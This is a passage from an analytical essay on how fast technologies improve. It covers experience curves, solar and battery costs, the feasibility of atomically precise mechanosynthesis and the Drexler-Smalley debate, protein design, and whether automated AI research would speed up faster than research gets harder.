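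Such measurements take a lot of work because they require decades of old performance figures for every domain, so the team tried to estimate the rates from patents instead. IPWatchdog, a news site about patents, describes an early version of the method, an equation based on how often later patents cite a domain's patents and how recent those patents are. For 28 domains, its results closely matched the measured rates. The fastest-improving domains included optical and wireless communications, magnetic resonance imaging and 3D printing, while batteries, wind turbines and combustion engines improved more slowly. So at least one manufacturing method, 3D printing, improved quickly, although it started from a very low level.

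*Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (2020) extended the method to nearly all US patents, sorted into 1,757 domains. According to MIT News, the earlier measurements had covered 30 domains with less than 15 percent of US patents. The paper used machine learning and analysed the network of citations between patents. Patents in fast-improving domains tend to be at the centre of this network, where many lines of invention meet, so the average position of a domain's patents helps predict how fast it improves.

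By this estimate, 82.7 percent of domains improve by less than 25 percent a year. Chips improve by 36.5 percent a year, and 201 domains, or about one in nine, improve faster than that. Most of the very fastest are kinds of software, which is consistent with the view that AI will speed up before factories do.

These figures count every domain equally, whether it covers cement or hair clips, so they don't mean that a ninth of the economy improves as fast as chips. They are also predictions, calibrated on the few domains with measured rates. But they make computing look less unusual than Smil's list does. The slowest of the measured domains improves about as fast as the fastest of Smil's long-run examples. One likely reason is that Smil mostly chose mature technologies and followed a single physical quantity, such as fuel use, for as long as a century.

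The divide is sharper in cost records. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) covers 66 technologies, from milk to memory chips. Thirteen, including corn, crude oil and nuclear electricity, showed no statistically significant improvement. Coal cost about as much as it had in 1890, after inflation.

Among the 53 that did improve, costs fell by 57 percent a year for DNA sequencing, 44 percent for hard disks, 39 percent for transistors, 36 percent for computer memory and 30 percent for laser diodes. Polyester fibre came next, at 11 percent. A cost has to fall by 41 percent a year to match the symposium's 70 percent, and only the costs of DNA sequencing and hard disks fell that fast.

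The wide gap between laser diodes and polyester may partly reflect what data Farmer and Lafond could find. Many of their records are for industrial chemicals and come from a book published in 1972. In the patent estimates, about 6 percent of domains fall between 25 percent a year and the rate for chips.

### Solar cells, batteries and DNA sequencing

Solar cells are the best-known case of a physical product that became much cheaper. Solar capacity cost $256 a watt in 1956 (about $1,910 in 2013 money) and 82 cents in 2013. Baumgärtner and Farmer (2026), in *Will national renewable costs continue declining?*, put a typical price at 26 cents a watt in 2023. The cost of panels has fallen by about 12 percent a year since 1990, and so has the rest of the cost of an installation, including wiring, labour and permits.

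Solar panels did this without shrinking. Sunlight delivers a limited amount of energy to each square metre, and today's panels capture only a few times as much of it as the first cells did, so nearly all of the saving came from making the same area more cheaply. Smil attributed progress in solar cells to the electronics revolution, and most of them are indeed made from silicon. But their costs fell much more slowly than the cost of transistors, as expected from the argument about size, though still several times faster than Smil's typical rate.

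In 1980 a kilowatt of wind capacity cost less than a tenth as much as a kilowatt of solar, but now it costs slightly more on average. Turbines got about 4 percent cheaper each year, while the costs of foundations, installation and the rest of a wind farm didn't fall. Baumgärtner and Farmer forecast that by 2050 solar electricity will cost about $8 per megawatt-hour and wind about $43.

According to the patent estimates, batteries and fuel cells improve by 13.3 percent a year, which is fast compared with steel but slow compared with chips. The energy a battery stores depends on how much chemical material it contains, so manufacturers can improve the chemistry but can't shrink the battery indefinitely.

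DNA sequencing fits the size argument better than it first appears to, because its product is information and a smaller sample of DNA yields the same sequence. Sequencing costs also fell unevenly, with year-to-year variation about as large as the trend. This matches Farmer and Lafond's finding that the technologies in their data that improved faster were also less predictable.

*The real cost of sequencing* describes long exponential trends such as Moore's law as a series of overlapping S-curves. Each new method improves slowly, then quickly, then levels off as another takes over. A trend therefore lasts only as long as engineers keep finding new methods. Even chipmakers have had trouble doing so. Soft Machines' *Economics after Moore's Law* notes that Intel lengthened its development cycle from two years to three.

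### Two rules for forecasting costs

Engineers have two simple rules for extending these trends. The general form of Moore's law has the cost of a technology fall by the same percentage every year:

c = c₀ × e^(−mt),

where t is time in years and m is the rate of decline. Wright's law, the experience curve, makes cost depend on total past output, y:

c = c₁ × y^(−α).

If α is 0.322, each doubling of total output cuts the cost by 20 percent, because 2^(−0.322) is 0.8. Theodore Wright found this kind of pattern in aircraft production in 1936.

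Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested these and four other rules on records of 62 technologies. They fitted each rule to the data up to a past date, then compared its forecasts with what happened afterwards. Wright's law did best, with Moore's law close behind. Nordhaus's combination of the two fitted past data well but forecast so badly that they left it out of the final comparison.

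Nagy and colleagues quoted Bill Gates's remark that people had been "spoiled and deeply confused by the IT model" into expecting exponential improvement elsewhere. Their data partly contradict him. Computing improved unusually fast, but exponential improvement is common, and the cost of beer followed the same kinds of curve as the cost of computer memory.

The two rules do about equally well because output usually grows exponentially too. If total output grows at a logarithmic rate r, Wright's law makes cost fall at the rate αr, which is Moore's law with m = αr. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) confirmed this relationship for 51 products and found Wright's law only slightly more accurate. The table converts some of the paper's estimates into annual percentages.

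| Product | Growth in total past output per year | Cost cut per doubling | Cost cut per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard disks | 84% | 47% | 45% |
| Transistors | 79% | 44% | 39% |
| Computer memory | 89% | 38% | 36% |
| Solar cells | 37% | 23% | 11% |
| Wind turbines | 43% | 5% | 4% |
| Beer | 16% | 15% | 4% |
| Aluminium | 10% | 13% | 2% |

Transistors became cheap so quickly partly because each doubling of total output cut their cost by a lot and partly because output doubled so often. If total output had grown by only 7 percent a year, the same experience curve would have lowered the cost by about 6 percent a year, half the rate for solar panels. But fast growth alone isn't enough, since wind turbine output grew faster than solar output with much less effect on cost.

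Forecasts from these rules are useful but rough. Farmer and Lafond treated the yearly change in the logarithm of cost as a steady trend plus random shocks of typical size K. With a trend estimated from n yearly changes, the typical error after T years is about

K × √(T + T²/n).

The first term comes from shocks that accumulate and the second from uncertainty about the trend. For solar cells K is about 0.15, so a ten-year forecast based on 33 years of changes would typically be wrong by a factor of about 1.7. A forecast made in 2013 would have been more accurate than that. Extending the 10 percent annual decline from the 2013 price gives roughly 30 cents a watt for 2023, and the actual price was 26.

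The rules give different forecasts when growth in output changes, as it would with self-copying factories. Solar power may soon provide a test. Baumgärtner and Farmer calculate that at current growth rates, solar and wind would supply all the world's useful energy by about 2036, so their growth has to slow before then. Under Wright's law, the slowdown would leave solar electricity at $12 to $15 per megawatt-hour in 2050 instead of $8. Baumgärtner and Farmer consider it an open question which rule to use, and Tsai, Berleant and colleagues (2023) likewise noted in *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* that no forecasting method is generally accepted as the best.

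### Does making more really cut costs?

A correlation between output and cost doesn't prove that making more of something makes it cheaper. Customers also buy more of a product when its price drops, and research elsewhere can lower costs while output happens to be growing. Lafond and colleagues stressed that nobody had established the causal link. They also suspected that the traditional figure of a 20 percent cost reduction per doubling reflects which products early researchers chose to study.

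The Second World War was close to an experiment on what lowers production costs, because the US government would have ordered aircraft and ships whether or not they were getting cheaper. *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* (2022) used a large collection of wartime records to separate the effect of production experience from that of technological progress that would have happened anyway. The two contributed roughly equally to the fall in costs.

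### Why complicated designs improve slowly

Wright's law describes how fast costs fall as production accumulates, but it doesn't explain why they fall so much faster for hard disks than for wind turbines. *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement* (McNerney, Farmer and colleagues, 2009) proposes a simple model that might explain the difference. The model treats a product as a set of parts, some of which affect others. For example, a bigger engine may require stronger brakes.

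In each round of the model, an inventor picks a part at random and tries a new version. This randomly changes the cost of that part and of every part that depends on it. The inventor keeps the new version if these parts now cost less in total, and otherwise goes back to the old one.

Suppose the cost of every part has already fallen to a tenth of its maximum, and a new version is equally likely to cost anything from zero to the maximum. If the inventor changes a part that affects nothing else, the chance of an improvement is 1 in 10. If the part affects two others, all three get new costs, and a saving on one is usually outweighed by increases in the others. The chance that their total cost falls is 0.3³ / 6, or about 1 in 220.

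When each part affects d parts, including itself, cost eventually falls with the number of attempts according to Wright's law, with

α = 1 / (γ × d).

Here γ measures how hard it is to find a cheaper version of a single part. When γ is 1, as in the example above, doubling the number of attempts cuts the cost by 50 percent if the parts are independent, 21 percent if each part affects three, and 7 percent if each affects ten. The 21 percent figure is close to the traditional 20 percent.

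The total number of parts does not affect this long-run rate. A machine with 10,000 parts that hardly affect one another can improve as fast as one with ten. In real products, some parts have many more connections than others, and the slowest-improving part eventually accounts for most of the cost. Progress then comes in rare, large steps, when someone improves that part.

*Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* combines this idea with the argument about size. In this model, a domain improves quickly if its parts interact little and its performance responds strongly to a change in some dimension of the design. Shrinking transistors improves chips a great deal, but changing any dimension of a house brings no similar gain.

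Inventors don't work entirely at random, and a good engineer can often see which changes will cause trouble. The model still gives some idea of what AI could add. In the experience curve, output stands in for the number of improvements people have tried, but an AI could try many designs in simulation without building any. With a thousand times as many attempts, a product whose parts each affect three would cost a tenth as much, while one whose parts each affect ten would still cost half as much. Designers could gain more by first finding a version with fewer connections between parts.

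Raw materials set another limit, which the model leaves out because it allows the cost of every part to fall toward zero. McNerney, Farmer and Trancik (2010), in *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future*, traced American costs from 1882 to 2006. The first power stations turned less than 3 percent of coal's energy into electricity. Average efficiency rose more than tenfold by about 1960, which greatly reduced fuel costs, but it has stayed between 32 and 34 percent since. With efficiency flat, fuel costs depended mainly on the price of coal, which had no long-term trend. Even if power stations became free to build, their electricity would cost at least as much as the coal they burn.

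### What faster-growing output would do to costs

Smil's argument concerns how quickly technologies improve, but manufacturing could also grow by making more of the same things. The robots and factories Binder describes could double in number every year or so using 2017 production methods. Slow improvement in steel or engines therefore doesn't rule out an industrial explosion, though the explosion would then produce a great many ordinary goods.

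Rapid growth in output would also speed up the improvement. The table assumes that every doubling of total output cuts costs by 20 percent.

| Growth in total output | Doubling time | Fall in cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| 7% a year | 10.2 years | 2% |
| 70% a year | 16 months | 16% |
| 100% a year | 1 year | 20% |
| 700% a year | 4 months | 49% |

The exponent α is 0.322, so output growth of 7 percent a year multiplies the cost by 1.07^(−0.322), or 0.98, each year, and growth of 70 percent multiplies it by 1.7^(−0.322), or 0.84. Factories that copied themselves every 16 months would grow by about 70 percent a year, so their products would become about 16 percent cheaper each year. That is faster than the price of solar panels has fallen, but well short of the 41 percent a year that would match computing, which would require total output to grow about fivefold a year. Nanofactories that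 doubled every four months, even after making their own solar panels, would exceed that growth rate for as long as they could keep doubling.

If experience causes only half of the decline, as the wartime records suggest, the figure for 70 percent growth drops from 16 percent a year to about 9. The other half comes from research and from advances in other industries, which wouldn't speed up just because factories multiplied, though AI might speed them up separately.

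Faster copying also doesn't increase the saving from each doubling of total output. Ten doublings multiply that total by about 1,000 and cut costs by 89 percent, whether they take a century at 7 percent growth or 13 years at 70 percent. Land, ore and energy limit the number of possible doublings, so faster copying lowers costs sooner but then reaches those limits.

People also need time to learn from what they have made. Costs fall along an experience curve because people notice faults and wasted steps and fix them in the next batch. If a factory and all its copies each copied themselves every day, there would be about a thousand factories after ten days, probably before anyone had found the first mistake in the design.

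## Whether machines can build with atomic precision at useful speed

The short copying times proposed for nanofactories mostly assume molecular machines that can each carry out about a million reactions a second with almost no mistakes. Nobody has built such a machine. For two decades, supporters relied on calculations, while critics pointed to known chemistry and to the way small machines jam. Since late 2025, researchers have also run experiments that use single molecules as tools to remove and add atoms at chosen places. The chemistry works well for a handful of reactions, but only at very low temperatures and very slowly.

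### Fat fingers and sticky fingers

Richard Smalley, who won the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for discovering hollow carbon molecules called fullerenes, was the best-known critic. In his 2001 Scientific American article *Of Chemistry, Love and Nanobots*, he argued that robots would never build things atom by atom. An atom forming a bond responds to the exact positions of all the atoms around it, so a robot would have to control those as well. The reaction happens in a space about a nanometre across, and the robot's fingers, themselves made of atoms, would be too fat to fit. They would also be too sticky, because an atom bonded to a finger might not come off in the right spot.

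Drexler replied in an open letter, and *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) introduced the exchange that followed. Drexler wrote that none of his designs had fingers. Mechanosynthesis would not need to handle each atom in a reactive molecule separately, because existing bonds hold the atoms together. Enzymes and ribosomes (the machines that make proteins in cells) also position molecules without fingers.

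Smalley replied that enzymes work in water, and that chemistry in water can't produce silicon crystals, steel, or most of the other materials modern technology needs. If Drexler had in mind something as selective as an enzyme but able to work without water, Smalley asked what it was.

Drexler answered that a nanofactory would use conveyors and positioning devices to bring molecules together, and would contain no enzymes. Keeping everything else out of reach would prevent most unwanted reactions. With well-chosen molecules, he expected millions of reactions a second, as reliable as the switches in a computer. Smalley replied that pushing two molecules together would certainly cause a reaction, but usually the wrong one. He thought very few reactions would work reliably this way.

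Foresight Institute's *Drexler challenges opponents of nanotechnology* (2004) reprints a later letter in which Drexler said some scientists endorsed Smalley's conclusions, but none would endorse the claim that controlled chemistry needs water. That claim was weak, since chemists make many things without water. The prediction of a short list was much stronger, and only experiments could test it.

### Heat, friction and unstable surfaces

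Richard Jones, a British physicist, worried more about whether the machinery would run. He turned these doubts into research questions in *Six challenges for molecular nanotechnology*, published on Soft Machines in 2005.

One concerned the constant jiggling that heat causes. If a support of stiffness k holds a tool in place, the tool typically strays from its position by

x = √(k_B × T / k),

where T is the temperature above absolute zero and k_B is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy. With a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre, the tool strays by about 0.02 nanometres at room temperature and 0.002 nanometres at 4 degrees above absolute zero. Neighbouring atoms in diamond are about 0.15 nanometres apart, so even the warm tool can aim at a single atom. Jones accepted Drexler's calculation on this point but doubted that it was enough. The bearings and mountings would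 shake as well, and nobody had simulated a complicated machine with all its parts shaking at once.

Friction was another worry. Small machines have a lot of surface for their volume, and their parts often stick together. Clean diamond surfaces should slide easily, but Jones pointed out that where researchers had run detailed simulations, Drexler's estimates of friction turned out much too low. Friction produces heat, and a nanofactory would have an enormous area of sliding surfaces in a small space.

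Atoms at a surface often rearrange themselves, and some tiny diamond particles have a skin of carbon that resembles graphite, so a gear that looks stable in design software might change shape. The heat could make this problem worse. Jones also asked how a factory could take in raw material while keeping out practically every molecule of water and oxygen, and noted that Drexler had given only an outline of the motor that would drive the machinery.

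In *Research challenges for the diamondoid mechanosynthesis path to advanced nanotechnology*, Freitas and Merkle (2008) answered a later article by Jones, calling the problems "research challenges, not showstoppers". Most diamond particles keep their structure if other atoms, such as hydrogen, cap the loose bonds on their surfaces. Experiments had also shown that friction can almost vanish between two surfaces whose atoms don't line up, an effect called superlubricity. Nobody had yet done intense research on diamond machinery, so the lack of results proved little.

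These are fair answers to the claim that the machines are impossible, but they don't show that the machines would work. Very low friction between two test surfaces doesn't establish how hot a box containing trillions of such surfaces would get. Jones wrote that if he were refereeing a proposal for a $50 million development programme, he would reject it but recommend $2 million for preliminary studies. In a separate reply to Drexler on Soft Machines, he didn't rule out such machines working at 3 degrees above absolute zero in an extremely good vacuum. The recent experiments took place in almost exactly those conditions.

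### What the official reviews concluded

The National Academies examined the question at the request of the US Congress and published their report in 2006. According to Open Philanthropy, the reviewers found no specific errors in Drexler's calculations but didn't trust them as forecasts. They said that nobody could yet predict the speed, error rate or energy efficiency of such a system, and they recommended funding experiments. Britain's Royal Society was more dismissive. It had seen no evidence in the scientific literature that such machines were possible, though its discussion was short and relied on only a few sources, including the letters between Drexler and Smalley.

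Open Philanthropy looked into atomically precise manufacturing in 2015, mainly by talking to five people who knew the subject well, including Drexler, Phoenix and Jones. It found no scientific consensus. The interviewees generally thought that some form of the technology was possible in principle, but disagreed about which materials it could handle and when it might arrive. They thought a sudden jump in dangerous abilities was extremely unlikely to surprise anyone watching the field closely, unless the work was secret.

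They also disagreed about how to begin. Drexler, Jones and Adam Marblestone, a scientific adviser to Open Philanthropy, preferred to start with soft biological materials such as proteins and DNA. Philip Moriarty, a physicist at the University of Nottingham, was more enthusiastic about moving atoms with microscopes, the method the new experiments use.

### A microscope with the tools and the workpiece swapped

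A scanning tunnelling microscope normally has a sharp metal tip that passes just above a surface. A small voltage makes electrons cross the gap, and the current depends so strongly on distance that the microscope can map individual atoms. Researchers at IBM used one to spell the company's name in atoms. But the tip is a poor chemical tool, because users seldom know exactly how the atoms at its end are arranged, and the arrangement can change whenever the tip touches something.

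Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues at CBN Nano Technologies, the Canadian company that took up the mechanosynthesis programme, solved this by swapping the roles of tip and surface in *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication* (2025). They replaced the sharp tip with a silicon pyramid about a fifth of a millimetre tall. Heating it to 1,200°C blunted the top and left a clean terrace tens of nanometres across, with its atoms in neat rows. They scattered tall, stiff molecules on the surface below.

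Each of these molecules acts as a sharp tip that points upwards. When the pyramid passes over one, the microscope uses that molecule to record an image of the terrace. The terrace is the workpiece and the molecules are the tools, so the researchers can change tools by moving the pyramid to another molecule. The new tool can also image what the last one did.

The main tool is a 49-atom molecule. Its body is a rigid carbon cage with one germanium atom at the top. Three legs attach the cage to the silicon below, and a pair of carbon atoms sticks up from the germanium. An iodine atom caps the pair to stop it from reacting too soon. Some molecules land in the wrong position, but the researchers can recognize them by their poor images and avoid them. Somewhereville's *Molecular Tools for Non-Planar Surface Chemistry*, by a chemist on the team, lists design rules from the company's earlier work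 on a simpler molecule. Among other things, a tool should be symmetrical and have a stiff body on loose legs that match the spacing of atoms on the surface.

Barrera and colleagues first used the tool to pull single hydrogen atoms off the terrace. They removed the iodine cap, lined the tool up with one hydrogen atom and set the voltage to zero. When the tool is at a distance, an energy barrier of about 1.2 electronvolts keeps the hydrogen in place. As the tool approaches, the barrier shrinks and then disappears, and the hydrogen moves to the tool, where its energy is about 2 electronvolts lower. Moving the tool closer is therefore enough to cause the reaction, even with almost no heat. The transfer worked in 27 of 28 trials.

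### One carbon transfer, step by step

Taking atoms away isn't enough to build anything. Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026), in *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, used the same kind of tool to add carbon, again at 4 degrees above absolute zero. A transfer goes like this:

1. The researchers scan the terrace, where hydrogen caps the silicon atoms, and choose a spot.
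2. They use voltage pulses to knock off two hydrogen atoms on opposite sides of a groove between rows. This leaves two silicon atoms that are ready to bond.
3. They move the tool away from the spot and raise the voltage until the iodine cap comes off.
4. They line the tool up with the midpoint between the two silicon atoms, set the voltage to zero and switch off the automatic height control.
5. They bring the surfaces together and pull them apart again, going 50 picometres (trillionths of a metre) closer each time. After each attempt they scan the terrace, and they stop when the image and the height of the tool change.
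6. They move to an unused tool and scan the spot again to check the result.

In the team's simulations, the outer carbon atom bonds to one of the silicon atoms when the surfaces meet. When they separate, either this new bond or the carbon's bond to the germanium has to break. The calculated strengths are 5.14 electronvolts for the carbon-silicon bond and 5.20 for the carbon-germanium bond. By these figures the carbon should be slightly more likely to leave with the tool, but in practice it nearly always stays behind. The pair then tips over, bonds to the second silicon atom, and stays there unchanged for days or weeks.

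The team could also place a second pair next to the first, then add another pair on top of each to make two chains of four carbon atoms. Nobody had reported such chains on silicon before.

| Step | Successes | Yield | Likely range of the true yield (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place a carbon pair | 184 of 197 | 93% | 89–96% |
| Place a second pair beside it | 71 of 73 | 97% | 91–99% |
| Extend one pair into a four-carbon chain | 45 of 49 | 92% | 81–97% |
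| Extend the other pair | 27 of 32 | 84% | 68–93% |

Multiplying the four yields gives a 70 percent chance of finishing all eight atoms without a mistake. The lower yield of the last step suggests that neighbouring structures can interfere. In one repeated failure, the new carbon may have bonded to the finished chain instead of the pair beside it. In 9 of all 351 attempts, the tool took a hydrogen atom from a nearby site instead of leaving its carbon.

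The largest pattern was an X made of nine separate pairs, or 18 carbon atoms. If each pair succeeds 93 percent of the time, a team would complete all nine without a failure about half the time.

### When the wrong reaction wins

On bare silicon, with no hydrogen to protect the neighbouring atoms, the tool was much less reliable. Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026) found in *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication* that it left its carbon behind in only 107 of 197 attempts. In many of the others, it pulled a silicon atom out of the surface. The molecules reacted when the researchers pushed them together, but often in the wrong way, much as Smalley predicted.

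The company found two ways around this. One was to cap the surface with hydrogen and clear only the two sites where the carbon should go, which raised the yield to the 93 percent in the table. For the other, Blue and colleagues redesigned the tool to remove silicon on purpose. They replaced the germanium atom with carbon, which binds the carbon pair more tightly, and shortened the legs. The new tool removed a silicon atom in all 63 attempts at 4 degrees above absolute zero and all 100 at 77 degrees above it, the temperature of liquid nitrogen.

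The tool succeeded in all 100 attempts, but by the statistical method the team used for its other results, its true success rate could be as low as 96 percent. It was still reliable enough to remove about ten atoms in sequence and carve an L shape. In another case, an operation left a loose silicon atom on the surface, and the researchers picked it up with another tool, which was a simple form of error correction.

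Biostasis' *Mechanosynthesis*, a commentary from a cryonics publication, concludes that fat and sticky fingers turned out to be design problems, not laws of nature. That is right for these reactions. The tools work in a vacuum without water, hold their carbon until they reach the target and then release it. Smalley's other prediction has held up better so far. Only four reactions have been shown to work reliably: removing hydrogen, removing silicon, adding carbon to silicon and adding carbon to carbon.

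The results also provide little evidence about Jones's objections, because the only machine with moving parts was an ordinary laboratory microscope, which had no tiny gears to overheat or stick. All the results come from one company, which has applied for patents and keeps its data private. Biostasis lists independent replication among the tests still to come. Freitas and Merkle co-wrote all three papers, so the work continues their old research programme and isn't an outside check on it.

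### AI at the controls

Much of the work at the microscope is making small decisions, such as which tool to use, whether the image has changed and how far to move next. AI could make many of them. In 2026, Oak Ridge National Laboratory, a US government research centre, reported that its AI-guided microscope had arranged 37 molecules in about 900 moves over 25 hours.

That is one move every 100 seconds, or about 40 minutes for the 24 moves each molecule takes. Arranging molecules is also different from making bonds between chosen atoms. But a machine that can run for 25 hours could gather far more data than a graduate student, and CBN's work needs a lot of data. Blue and colleagues sorted images from hundreds of reactions to learn which appearance went with which result, and they mention machine learning as a way to do this.

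AI could help most by designing tools and testing many more reactions, which would show whether Smalley's short list can be extended. It can't do much about the time a microscope takes to scan, because the pyramid would still have to pass back and forth over the surface even if every decision were instant.

### From 18 atoms to a gram

A factory would need far better reliability. If each step succeeds with probability p and nobody corrects the mistakes, all n steps succeed with probability pⁿ.

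| Success rate per step | Chance that 100 steps all succeed | Number of steps with an even chance of no mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| 93% | 1 in 1,400 | About 10 |
| 99% | 37% | 69 |
| 99.99% | 99% | 6,900 |
| 99.9999999% | Almost certain | 690 million |

Each of the tiny cubes in Phoenix's nanofactory would contain up to 1.4 billion atoms, or 700 million carbon pairs. Even with one mistake in a billion steps, only about half the cubes would be perfect. Drexler proposes building in spare parts so that a machine can work despite some flaws.

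Correcting mistakes as they happen would help even more. If the researchers could detect and undo every failure, 100 steps at 93 percent would take about 108 attempts, plus the repairs, instead of 1,400 fresh starts. They can already detect most failures by scanning the site after every attempt. Undoing them is harder, because a misplaced carbon pair bonds as firmly as a correctly placed one. A factory that stopped to scan after every step would also be very slow.

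Speed is the bigger gap. Cowie and colleagues don't report how long a transfer takes, but each one needs several scans, so one a minute is a generous assumption. A gram of carbon contains 2.5 × 10²² pairs of atoms. At one pair a minute, a single microscope would take about 5 × 10¹⁶ years to place them, more than three million times the age of the universe.

To make the gram in an hour, a factory would have to place 7 × 10¹⁸ pairs a second. That would take 7 trillion tools, each working at Drexler's rate of a million operations a second. If each tool did one operation a minute, the factory would need 60 million times as many tools.

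Once the energy barrier has gone, atoms can change places in far less than a millionth of a second, so the reaction itself probably isn't what makes the process slow. Nearly all the time goes into finding the tool, lining it up, moving it closer in small steps and scanning after each one. A machine whose tools were always in known positions could skip most of this. Jones asked whether heat and shaking would make such a machine inaccurate at a million strokes a second, and no experiment has tested this.

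The heat from the reactions would be manageable. If each one released 2 electronvolts, as the hydrogen transfer does, and each carbon pair needed only one reaction, making a kilogram an hour would give off about 2 kilowatts, roughly as much as an electric kettle. Friction in the machinery could add much more, and Jones disputed the estimates of that friction.

Seven trillion tools is not an impossible number, since it is about the number of transistors on 42 of the silicon chips in Nvidia's newest AI processors. With one tool in every square 100 nanometres across, they would all fit on a square sheet 26 centimetres wide. But transistors stay still, while these tools or their workpieces would have to move with an accuracy finer than the width of an atom. Barrera and colleagues have etched arrays of silicon points about 4 micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre) apart, though only to study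 the effects of heating. If every point in such an array carried its own workpiece and they all moved together, the tools below would have to stand in a matching grid, but at present the tools land at random positions.

The tools are also single-use. Each is a molecule that weighs about 20 times as much as the two carbon atoms it delivers, so making a gram of product would use up about 20 grams of tools. That is fine for an experiment, since ordinary chemistry makes the molecules in bulk and a gram contains more than 10²¹ of them. But a factory running at a million operations a second would have to reload or replace each tool a million times a second. Biostasis reports that Freitas, Merkle and their collaborators have studied reloading on computers, but that the experiments have not yet included it.

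A nanofactory also needs three-dimensional parts such as gears, bearings and housings, but everything the company has built so far lies on the surface or just below it. The longest continuous piece of carbon it has built is four atoms long. Building upwards would mean adding carbon to carbon many times, and the yield for that step was 92 percent on the first chain and 84 percent on the one beside it.

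Self-copying is even further off. The largest carbon pattern has 18 atoms of one element, while a single tool has 49 atoms of five elements, including germanium, oxygen and iodine. Nobody has used one of these tools to build another. Even a tool that could copy itself would not be a factory, because most of a factory would be machinery for moving the tools. If that machinery came from chip makers, it would be one more vitamin part, meaning a part the system cannot make for itself. With these steps missing, Hall's forecast for nanotechnology looks very unlikely to come true on time, even if AI greatly speeds up the research.

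### The route through proteins and DNA

Unlike the microscope, living cells run vast numbers of molecular machines in parallel, reuse them and make more. Works in Progress' *Nanotechnology's spring* (2022) describes Drexler's 1981 proposal to start from these machines. Proteins serve as motors, pumps, cables and conveyor belts inside cells, so someone who could design new proteins could design new machines.

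A protein is a chain of small molecules called amino acids, folded into a particular shape. Human ribosomes build proteins by adding about two amino acids a second, and bacterial ones are faster. Laboratory machines that make proteins add one every two and a half minutes, so the human ribosome is about 300 times as fast.

Ribosomes also do well by the standard of the nanofactory designs. An average amino acid in a protein weighs about 110 atomic mass units (a hydrogen atom weighs about one) and a human ribosome about 4.3 million. At two amino acids a second, a ribosome makes its own weight in protein in

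4,300,000 / (110 × 2) ≈ 20,000 seconds,

or about five and a half hours. Phoenix's nanofactory would take nine to twelve hours to copy itself. So a molecular machine can work fast enough to double its own mass within a day, at room temperature and in enormous numbers. Cells have done it for billions of years.

For a long time the difficulty was designing proteins. Each position in a chain of 100 amino acids can hold any of 20 kinds, so there are about 10¹³⁰ possible chains, and most of them don't fold into anything useful. AI has helped most with this problem. AlphaFold, a system from Google DeepMind, predicts a protein's shape from its sequence. Programs such as RFdiffusion, from David Baker's laboratory at the University of Washington, propose new proteins with a chosen shape. Baker shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of Google DeepMind for this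 kind of work. Designers can now order a sequence on a computer and have bacteria make the protein.

DNA is easier to design by hand because its strands bind by simple pairing rules. In DNA origami, researchers choose sequences that make the strands fold into a planned two- or three-dimensional shape. Works in Progress describes a proposal, supported by Marblestone, to build a molecular 3D printer with a frame and moving parts made of DNA. It would assemble stiff synthetic molecules called spiroligomers. These building blocks would be much larger than a carbon pair, so the printer would need fewer steps to make an object of the same size, but it couldn't place each atom independently.

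Drexler planned to use machines of this kind to build a second generation, made from harder materials, that could work without water. Jones doubted that anyone could make this change, because proteins need water and depend on being flexible and in constant motion, while diamond machinery needs a vacuum and has to be stiff. In Soft Machines, Jones called the two environments completely incompatible and said that nobody had a concrete proposal for getting from one to the other. Better protein design gives engineers more ways to attempt the change, but a program trained on natural proteins has few examples of building in diamond to learn from.

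Proteins and DNA might still be useful in manufacturing without that second generation. Companies already use bacteria to make insulin and enzymes for washing powder. But however fast the bacteria multiply, people have to grow the sugar that feeds them and build the tanks they grow in.

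## Whether AI research speeds up faster than it gets harder

Research in most fields gets harder over time, because people find the easy ideas first. But self-improving AI would also gain researchers, since each improvement would let it run more or better copies of itself. Whether progress sped up or slowed down would depend on which effect was stronger.

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) provides the best-known measurements of how fast research gets harder. It defines research productivity as a field's rate of progress divided by its number of researchers. Keeping up Moore's law took more than 18 times as many researchers by 2017 as in the early 1970s, so research productivity in chips fell by about 6.8 percent a year. Research productivity fell by about 5 percent a year in crop seeds, and by about as much in the treatment of cancer and heart disease.

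Across the US economy, research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s while productivity growth has slowed, so research productivity has fallen by a factor of 41. Bloom and colleagues measured effort as spending on research and other intellectual products, divided by the pay of highly educated workers. This measure is crude because the spending includes films and music, but better accounting would hardly remove a 41-fold drop.

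Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* objects to the word "harder". Chips had become about 32 million times as dense since the early 1970s, so the latest doubling added far more transistors than the first. On this view, it is odd to expect the latest doubling to take only as many people as the first.

The important quantity for self-improving AI is r, the number of times output doubles for each doubling of research effort. Chip density grew at a logarithmic rate of about 35 percent a year while research effort on chips grew by 6.8 percent, so r was about 5 for chips. Research effort in the whole economy grew by 4.3 percent a year. Even if it produced all of the 2 percent annual growth in American incomes, r for the whole economy was less than 0.5.

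Chips improved at a steady pace for decades despite an r of 5, because people did the research and their number grew by a few percent a year however good the chips became. A high r leads to acceleration only when the product does the research.

### When AI supplies the researchers

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, explains the loop with an imaginary AI that writes one research paper a month. After two months and two papers, its software is efficient enough to run two copies on the same chips. Suppose the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that takes 18. Two copies would write the six papers in three months, and four copies would write the 18 in four and a half months. Each doubling takes longer than the last, so progress keeps slowing.

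Now suppose the first doubling of efficiency requires two papers, the second three, and the third four and a half. The first still takes two months, but the second takes a month and a half and the third a little over a month. If the pattern continued, efficiency would become infinite after eight months. Research gets harder in both versions, but the number of papers per doubling grows faster than the workforce only in the version that fizzles.

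Economists usually write this as an equation that Jones, one of Bloom's co-authors, introduced in 1995:

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1 − β).

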